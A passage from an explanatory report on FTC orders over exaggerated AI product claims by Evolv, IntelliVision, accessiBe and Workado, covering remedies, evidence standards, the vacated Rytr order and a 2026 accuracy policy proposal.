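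Many customers were happy with Evolv's scanners. Cera and Koppelman interviewed school security directors who planned to keep theirs. One, in Madera, California, had asked law enforcement officers to walk through with "every weapon imaginable" before he trusted the system. He acknowledged that small knives could get through on lighter settings. The publisher of Cera and Koppelman's article is affiliated with an investment fund that held Evolv shares at the time, so it had a financial interest in good news about the company.

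In Alexandria, Virginia, 84% of nearly 1,900 survey respondents disagreed that screening took too long. This gives some support to the claim about speed, though respondents were not directly comparing Express with a metal detector. In Prince William County, Virginia, staff found no guns in the first school year with Express, and 72% fewer other weapons than the year before. The drop could mean that students brought fewer weapons or that the scanners missed more of them.

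### Ferguson and Holyoak on Evolv

Ferguson and fellow commissioner Melissa Holyoak supported the allegations against Evolv but disagreed about whether the FTC could make the company let some schools cancel their contracts.

The FTC had sued under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which allows a court to issue a permanent injunction. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Section 13(b) does not allow a court to make a company pay for past violations. Section 19(b) does allow a court to order refunds, and to undo contracts (rescission) or rewrite their terms (reformation).

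Holyoak (2024), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, argued that the cancellation right amounted to reformation of the contracts. The contracts had no such right until the FTC's order added it. It also worked like a refund, because a school that cancelled would no longer owe the remaining fees.

Ferguson thought the order was "on the very edge" of the FTC's authority but within it. He argued that under traditional contract law, rescission also requires refunding what the customer has already paid, which this order did not do. It only stopped Evolv from enforcing contracts it had allegedly won through deception. He treated continued enforcement as an ongoing violation, which an injunction can address.

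Ferguson's argument answers the point about rescission well, but he never addresses reformation, which can change a contract's terms without any repayment. Holyoak's example also overstates what Ferguson's view would allow. She imagines a dealer who tricks a car buyer into an extended warranty and service contract, and says Ferguson's view would let the FTC undo the purchase. On his reasoning, the FTC could stop the dealer from collecting future payments but could not get back what the buyer had already paid.

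### What accessiBe promised

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) publishes a detailed accessibility standard, WCAG, as a list of testable criteria. Every meaningful picture needs "alt text", a written equivalent that screen-reader programs can read aloud to blind users. Visitors must be able to operate everything with a keyboard. Tables need coded headers so that blind users hear which column a number belongs to.

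Version 2.1 contains 78 criteria (72 according to the FTC's complaint) at three levels: A, AA and AAA. The US government and most experts use AA as the working standard. A website meets it only if every element satisfies all the relevant criteria at levels A and AA.

accessiBe's plug-in, accessWidget, needs only one line of code. When a visitor opens a page, the line loads software that changes the page as it appears in that visitor's browser, without permanently altering the website's own code. One part of the software is a menu for enlarging text, changing colours or pausing animations. The other uses AI to change what a screen reader receives, for example by adding alt text to a picture or a label to a button. If the label is wrong, the screen reader will read out the wrong label, and a blind visitor may have no way of knowing.

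According to the FTC's *In the Matter of accessiBe Inc*, the company said the menu covered 30% of WCAG's requirements immediately and the AI handled the other 70% within 48 hours. The AI would then rescan the site every 24 hours to fix anything new. One video promised that "every business" could comply within 48 hours "for only $490 per year".

Even very accurate AI would struggle to keep that promise. If it wrote acceptable alt text for 99% of pictures, and its mistakes were independent of one another, it would have only about a 5% chance of getting every picture right in an online shop with 300 product photographs. The shop's menus and forms would need checking too.

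### The failures on websites using the plug-in

The FTC alleges that testers found much cruder mistakes. On restaurant websites, the alt text for pictures of steak included "Brown bread on white ceramic plate". A screen reader announced that a menu's dessert tab was selected while the page listed appetisers. It read a five-star rating as a "previous" button and a mortgage calculator's 20% down payment as "text". Some headings were wrong, and some tables had no usable headers. Keyboard users could enter a search box but not leave it.

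The basic accessWidget product also did not fix PDFs, videos, or pages on another company's website, such as an outside checkout. The FTC says accessiBe disclosed these limits inadequately, if at all, in places such as its terms of service, far from the headline promise.

Like Evolv's missed knife, these examples disprove the claim about "any website" but don't show how often the product fails. The complaint says only that problems occurred "in a number of instances". The examples also don't show that accessWidget failed to improve websites. To show that, testers would have to compare the same pages with the plug-in on and off.

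The strongest evidence came from accessiBe's own testers, who, according to the complaint, checked websites by hand and found errors on nearly all of them. The FTC does not say how many sites they tested, but accessiBe had these results and so had no reasonable basis for promising full compliance on every site.

### Why automated checks are not enough

Software can often prove that a website breaks the rules. A program can detect in milliseconds that a product photograph has no alt text. But the same check would pass a photograph of a steak described as "Brown bread on white ceramic plate", because the text exists and reads like a description. Someone has to look at the picture to catch the error.

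Image recognition could catch that mistake, but good alt text also depends on why the picture is there. A photograph of a jumper might need a description of its colour and cut in an online shop, but only the wearer's name in a news story. Similarly, a program can confirm that a button has a label, but that doesn't establish that someone using a keyboard can finish booking a table.

The FTC cites the W3C and accessibility specialists at Utah State University, who say that no automated tool alone can determine whether a site meets the standard and that people have to test it too. That undermines accessiBe's promise of compliance "with no human intervention", which appeared in a review on the website Webdesigner Depot. If the AI cannot reliably determine whether a page complies, its own scan cannot prove that it has fixed the page.

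### Paid reviews and the reaction to accessiBe

That review, from September 2020, looked independent. The FTC alleges that accessiBe paid $1,900 for it and approved the text before publication. Webdesigner Depot had also received accessWidget for four websites in exchange for advertising. After readers complained, it added a line in small print at the end saying it had published the post "in partnership with" accessiBe.

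accessiBe allegedly paid $850 for another review, on uxplanet.org, and hired a marketing company to produce many more and push criticism down Google's search results. In some cases it asked publishers to leave out the word "sponsored", even though employees and others had warned that this was deceptive. The arrangement resembles Evolv's with the stadium testers. Both companies allegedly shaped an outside assessment and then presented it as impartial, which mattered all the more because few school boards or small shops could test the product themselves.

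Some of the people the plug-in was supposed to help had been objecting to it for years. Haben Girma, a deafblind disability rights lawyer, complained to the FTC about accessiBe. The National Federation of the Blind revoked the company's sponsorship of its 2021 convention. Another accessibility advocate ran a website called Overlay False Claims, which cited the uxplanet.org article as an example of an advertisement presented as journalism. According to the FTC, accessiBe knew about the site by December 2021 and tracked it as part of its monitoring of negative comments online.

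The company dropped some of its advertising agencies after a review in June 2022. It did not start checking reviews already online until April 2023, when it asked only some publishers to disclose the payments or take the articles down. It settled without admitting or denying the FTC's allegations.

The commissioners approved the settlement 5-0. Ferguson wrote a separate statement, which Holyoak joined. The FTC lists it as a concurrence, so this time neither dissented from any part of the order.

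## What the four orders require and what has followed

All four companies can keep selling their products. Each order bars certain claims unless the company has adequate evidence when it makes them, which Section 5 already required. The orders add a penalty for making unsupported claims again, and they require the companies to keep records and report to the FTC. Three of the orders also include measures for existing customers.

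The table lists the terms of the four orders. The IntelliVision column follows the text the FTC proposed in December 2024. Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies* (2025) quotes matching wording from the final order.

| | Evolv | IntelliVision | accessiBe | Workado |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 5 December 2024 | 8 January 2025 | 21 April 2025 | 21 August 2025 |
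| Type | Stipulated court order | Consent order | Consent order | Consent order |
| Claims restricted | Detection, false alarms, speed, labour costs, test results and other material features of any product | Accuracy, bias and spoofing claims for facial recognition | WCAG compliance and performance of automated accessibility tools; paid reviews | Effectiveness of any AI-content detector |
| Evidence required | Competent and reliable evidence | Competent and reliable testing | Competent and reliable evidence | Competent and reliable evidence, scientific where appropriate |
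| Money | None | None | $1 million | None |
| Notice to customers | Offer to cancel, sent to certain schools | None | None about the settlement | Email to subscribers |
| Records | Create for 10 years, keep each for 5 | Create for 15 years, keep each for 5 | Create for 10 years, keep each for 5 | Create for 10 years, keep each for 5 |
| Compliance reports | One, after a year | One, after a year | One, after a year | Four, one a year |
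| Duration | Ban on unsupported claims is permanent | 20 years | 20 years | 20 years |

The 20-year terms restart if the government sues over a violation, unless the company wins. Law firms give later dates for two of the orders (13 January for IntelliVision and 28 August for Workado), probably because a consent order takes effect only when the FTC publishes it.

### How the FTC can enforce the orders

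A federal magistrate judge in Massachusetts signed Evolv's order, and the court kept jurisdiction over it. Evolv did not have to pay anything over its first false claims. If it breaks the order, for example by making false claims again, the FTC can ask the court to hold it in contempt, and the court could then fine it or make it compensate customers.

The other three orders come from the FTC itself. A first deceptive claim carries no fine under Section 5, but violating a final consent order does. Hunton's *FTC Issues Proposed Consent Order Against IntelliVision for False or Misleading Claims* put the maximum at $51,744 per violation in December 2024. The consent agreement accessiBe signed allows a penalty for each violation, and its order counts each day of late payment as a separate violation. At the 2024 rate, paying ten days late could have cost accessiBe $517,440, more than half of what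 it owed. The government has to sue in federal court to collect these penalties, and the money goes to the Treasury rather than to customers.

The FTC can also set aside a consent order on its own authority. To change Evolv's order, it would have to persuade the court.

### Evolv's offer to schools

As Holyoak noted, a school that left its multi-year contract early still owed Evolv the fees for the whole term. The FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) contains the solution the judge approved, which gave certain schools 60 days to cancel and owe nothing for the period after the cancellation date. The *AMG* ruling meant they could not get back what they had already paid.

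The offer covered schools that signed between 1 April 2022 and 30 June 2023. It excluded any that had first run a pilot of at least 30 days, had bought 15 or more scanners, or had added scanners more than 45 days after deploying the first ones. The first and third exclusions make sense if the aim was to release schools that had relied on Evolv's marketing, since a school that ran a pilot or later added scanners had already seen them in use. The exclusion for buying 15 or more is harder to justify, because a large district could have believed the same advertisements and the order gives no reason for excluding it.

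Evolv (2025) reported that five of the 65 eligible customers cancelled. Those five had 24 of the group's 237 scanners and paid about $445,000 a year, or about 11% of the $3.9 million a year that Evolv had earlier estimated was at risk. All five asked to keep their scanners until the end of the school year. Four other eligible customers bought a total of ten more scanners.

Evolv presented the 92% who stayed as a sign of the product's value to schools. Some schools were clearly pleased with it. But schools kept their contracts by default, and any that cancelled got no refund and might have had to find another way to screen students. The figure shows how few schools wanted to leave on those terms. It doesn't measure how many knives Express catches.

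### Money, emails and tests

accessiBe's customers had paid for a level of compliance that they allegedly did not get, and theirs is the only case of the four in which the FTC collected money. The FTC ordered the company to pay $1 million within eight days and hand over the customer details needed for refunds. At $490 a year, the payment would cover one year's subscription for about 2,040 websites. The FTC can spend the money on other relief if refunds prove impracticable, and anything left over goes to the Treasury. No announcement of refunds has turned up as of late 2026, so it is unclear whether customers have received anything.

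Several commenters on the settlement doubted that $1 million was enough to deter anyone, and the company Accessible Web asked for a larger payment. In its replies, the FTC (2025) said the order "provides comprehensive relief overall" but did not explain how it set the amount.

The FTC has not said why Workado and IntelliVision paid nothing. One possible reason is that a court can order refunds in this kind of case only if the FTC first wins a final order and then shows that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Employees had allegedly warned accessiBe that hiding its payments for reviews was deceptive, which would have helped the FTC meet the second requirement. The FTC alleged nothing as clear against Workado or IntelliVision.

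Workado's remedy addresses a different harm, that subscribers might still trust the detector's results. By 17 February 2026, the company had to send them an email, worded by the FTC, saying that it had claimed 98% accuracy and that the FTC said it lacked proof. The email doesn't mention how the model performed on non-academic text. A teacher who had used the detector on essays would learn that the advertised figure was unsupported, but not that the detector might miss nearly half of AI-written essays. Free users were not on the mailing list.

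The Center for AI and Digital Policy asked the FTC to make Workado publish on its website how well the detector works and tell subscribers they could cancel. The FTC declined, and it also declined a request from EPIC and the Center for independent testing. It replied that a company's evidence may include independent tests but the order was already adequate. Publishing the error rates would have been easy for Workado and would have helped customers more than the email did.

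IntelliVision sold mainly to manufacturers, and the people whose doors its software controlled had little chance of checking it, so the order focuses on future testing. If the company claims that its software is accurate, unbiased or hard to fool, it must have tested that software and documented the results, the methods and the number of different people in the photographs. The number of people would show whether the company had tested on many pictures of only a few people. The FTC also requires records of demographics and skin tone "if applicable", which they surely would be for any claim about bias, although the order does not define bias.

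### What counts as adequate evidence

Three of the orders define "competent and reliable evidence" in the same way, as tests, analyses, research, studies or other evidence based on professional expertise. Qualified people must have "conducted and evaluated" it "in an objective manner", and the profession must generally accept that such evidence gives accurate and reliable results. The IntelliVision order defines testing in almost the same way, but other kinds of evidence are not enough.

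The other three companies must also weigh their evidence "in light of the entire body of relevant and reliable evidence". Under this requirement, Evolv could not rely on the favourable version of the stadium report and ignore the longer one. Workado's evidence must also meet a "timeliness" standard, which matters for a detector because people keep switching to new chatbots.

These definitions work best where a profession has already agreed on how to test a product. Facial recognition developers can use NIST's methods, but sellers of AI-text detectors have fewer established methods to use. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) said the standards for AI performance claims were still developing and would probably require information about both training and testing.

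### A procedure for other companies

The orders bind only these four companies, but others can use them to work out what the FTC is likely to expect. The maker of the mushroom app could support its claim of 99% accuracy in five steps:

1. Fix the claim. The company decides which species and what kinds of photographs the 99% covers, and what the picture of a family frying mushrooms implies. This step is inferred, although all four orders cover implied claims as well as express ones.
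2. Choose the test conditions. It photographs wild mushrooms as a user would and keeps those pictures separate from the training ones. Workado must keep documents on why its test data suits the "expected use cases" and on any steps it took to prevent such overlap. For the other companies, the step is inferred from the general standard of evidence.
3. Test before publishing. All four orders require the company to have its evidence when it makes the claim. Only IntelliVision's evidence must always include a test of the product.
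4. Keep the protocol and data. The orders require this in detail for Workado and IntelliVision. Those two and accessiBe must also keep results that contradict their claims. Evolv's order does not mention test data specifically, only the records needed to show compliance.
5. Retest when the product or the claim changes. This is inferred. Workado comes closest to having such a duty, because it needs timely evidence every time it repeats a claim. If an update changes how the app identifies mushrooms, last year's score belongs to a different product.

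The records listed in Workado's order include any "confusion matrices", tables showing how many items of each kind the system got right and wrong. Such a table would have prevented the mix-up over whether 53% was the detector's accuracy or its detection rate.

None of the orders sets a sample size. If the mushroom app identifies 297 of 300 specimens correctly, it scores 99%, but its true accuracy could plausibly be from about 97% to 99.8%. The orders don't settle whether that result is enough to advertise 99% accuracy. As with the knives, showing that the app is at least 99% accurate would take about 300 correct answers in a row, or a larger test with a few mistakes.

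The orders also set no minimum performance standard, because they regulate what a company claims about its product. Evolv could sell a scanner that catches 58% of knives as long as it doesn't suggest that the scanner catches more, and schools would still have to decide whether 58% is enough.

### Why the FTC set aside the Rytr order

There appears to be no public allegation that any of the four companies has broken its order, and no sign that the FTC has changed one. The FTC's case summaries, including *Workado, LLC* and *accessiBe Inc*, mention nothing after the final orders. This is only weak evidence of compliance, because the orders don't require the companies to publish the reports they send to the FTC.

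The FTC dropped its order against Rytr, an AI writing tool it had pursued in Operation AI Comply. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House had told the agency to review its existing orders and seek to change any that "unduly burden AI innovation". Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) reported the decision on 22 December. It was the first FTC action under that part of the plan, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*.

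Rytr's case rested on a different legal theory from the other four. The FTC alleged that Rytr had given its users the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive others by offering a tool that could write fake customer reviews, and that offering the tool was also unfair. It had not accused the company of exaggerating what its software could do.

In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the commissioners rejected both arguments. They said a supplier can be liable for someone else's deception if it provides deceptive marketing material, if its product is inherently deceptive, or if it knows or should know that the customer will use the product to break the law. The complaint had shown that some users generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but not that anyone published them or that Rytr knew of any deception. On unfairness, the commissioners found that the complaint did not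 adequately allege substantial harm, or that any harm outweighed the tool's legitimate uses.

The commissioners were right that the original case had a gap on publication. They were less convincing on the likelihood of harm, because it is hard to think of an honest reason for one person to generate thousands of reviews. Their reasoning doesn't undermine the four accuracy orders, which concern what the sellers themselves told customers. The commissioners also promised to keep pursuing companies that "deceive consumers about the capabilities of their generative AI", and cited DoNotPay as an example. Ferguson, who chaired the FTC when it dropped the Rytr order, had supported all four accuracy cases.

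### Later cases and a new use of "accuracy"

The FTC has continued to bring cases over AI claims. In August 2025 it sued Air AI, a seller of conversational AI software, alleging that the company misled small businesses with promises about earnings and refunds. The case is closer to Automators than to Workado, because much of the alleged deception concerned money rather than the software's accuracy. A year later, the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 over false claims about an AI-powered marketing service called "Active Listening".

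In July 2026 the agency also proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. Companies that "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with AI laws in Colorado and other states risk deceiving consumers, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. PYMNTS's *FTC Proposal Puts AI Developers at Center of State-Federal Regulatory Conflict* (2026) explains that the legal risk comes from failing to disclose such changes clearly.

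This proposal would be much harder to apply than the rule in the four cases. Testers can put a knife in a bag and see whether Evolv's scanner finds it. They often have no comparable way to establish what a chatbot's accurate answer would have been before its developer adjusted it, especially on a disputed subject. Ferguson had raised a similar concern about the word "bias" in the IntelliVision case. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, object that the government "may not install itself as the arbiter of truth" and want the FTC to withdraw the statement. It is unclear whether the agency has since adopted the statement.
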